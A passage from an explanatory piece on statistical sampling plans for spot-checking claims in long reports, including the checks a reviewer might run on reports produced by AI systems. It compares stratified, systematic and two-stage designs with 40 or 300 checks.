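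Leaving out the 7% for the first half, which may look high after 40 clean checks, would encourage readers to treat that half as error-free.

### With 40 checks or 300

With 40 checks, four strata are too many. Using two halves, with 16 checks in the first and 24 in the second, keeps the same emphasis on the late part. If every check is clean, the upper bound on the error rate is still 17% for the first half and 12% for the second. For the example report, all 40 checks come back clean about 16% of the time under this plan, compared with 21% for a simple random sample.

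No pass rule works well with only 40 checks. If the reviewer rejects the document at the first error, a report with a 1% error rate fails about one time in three. If the reviewer tolerates one error in each half, the second half of the example report passes about half the time. A check of this size can catch a very bad document but can't show that one is good. The European Commission lets auditors cap the sample at 50 items only for programmes whose controls have one of the two best ratings. Similarly, 40 checks make more sense for the latest report from an AI system with a good record on similar work than for the first report from a new one.

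A reviewer who is mainly worried about a burst of errors can check every 25th claim from a random start. At least one of the 40 checks will always land in a burst of 38 claims, while 40 random checks miss it about 21% of the time.

With 300 checks, a reviewer can realistically look for the bad part as well as judge the whole document. They could first check 20 random claims in each tenth of the document and keep the other 100 checks for a second stage. In the first stage, they would find about six errors in the last four tenths of the example report and about one in the first six tenths. In the hard middle document, they would find about six errors in the fifth tenth. They could then check the remaining 80 claims in that tenth, which would uncover all 29 of its errors and leave 20 checks unused.

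The tenth that looks worst in the first stage may look that way only by chance. Even when errors are scattered at random, about a third of the time at least one tenth has three or more errors in its 20 checks. The reviewer should therefore use only the second-stage checks to decide whether that tenth is bad. The overall error rate should come from the first 200 checks, which give a standard error of about 1.2 points. A simple random sample of all 300 checks would reduce that to 0.9 points, but would leave no checks for investigating the tenths that look worst.
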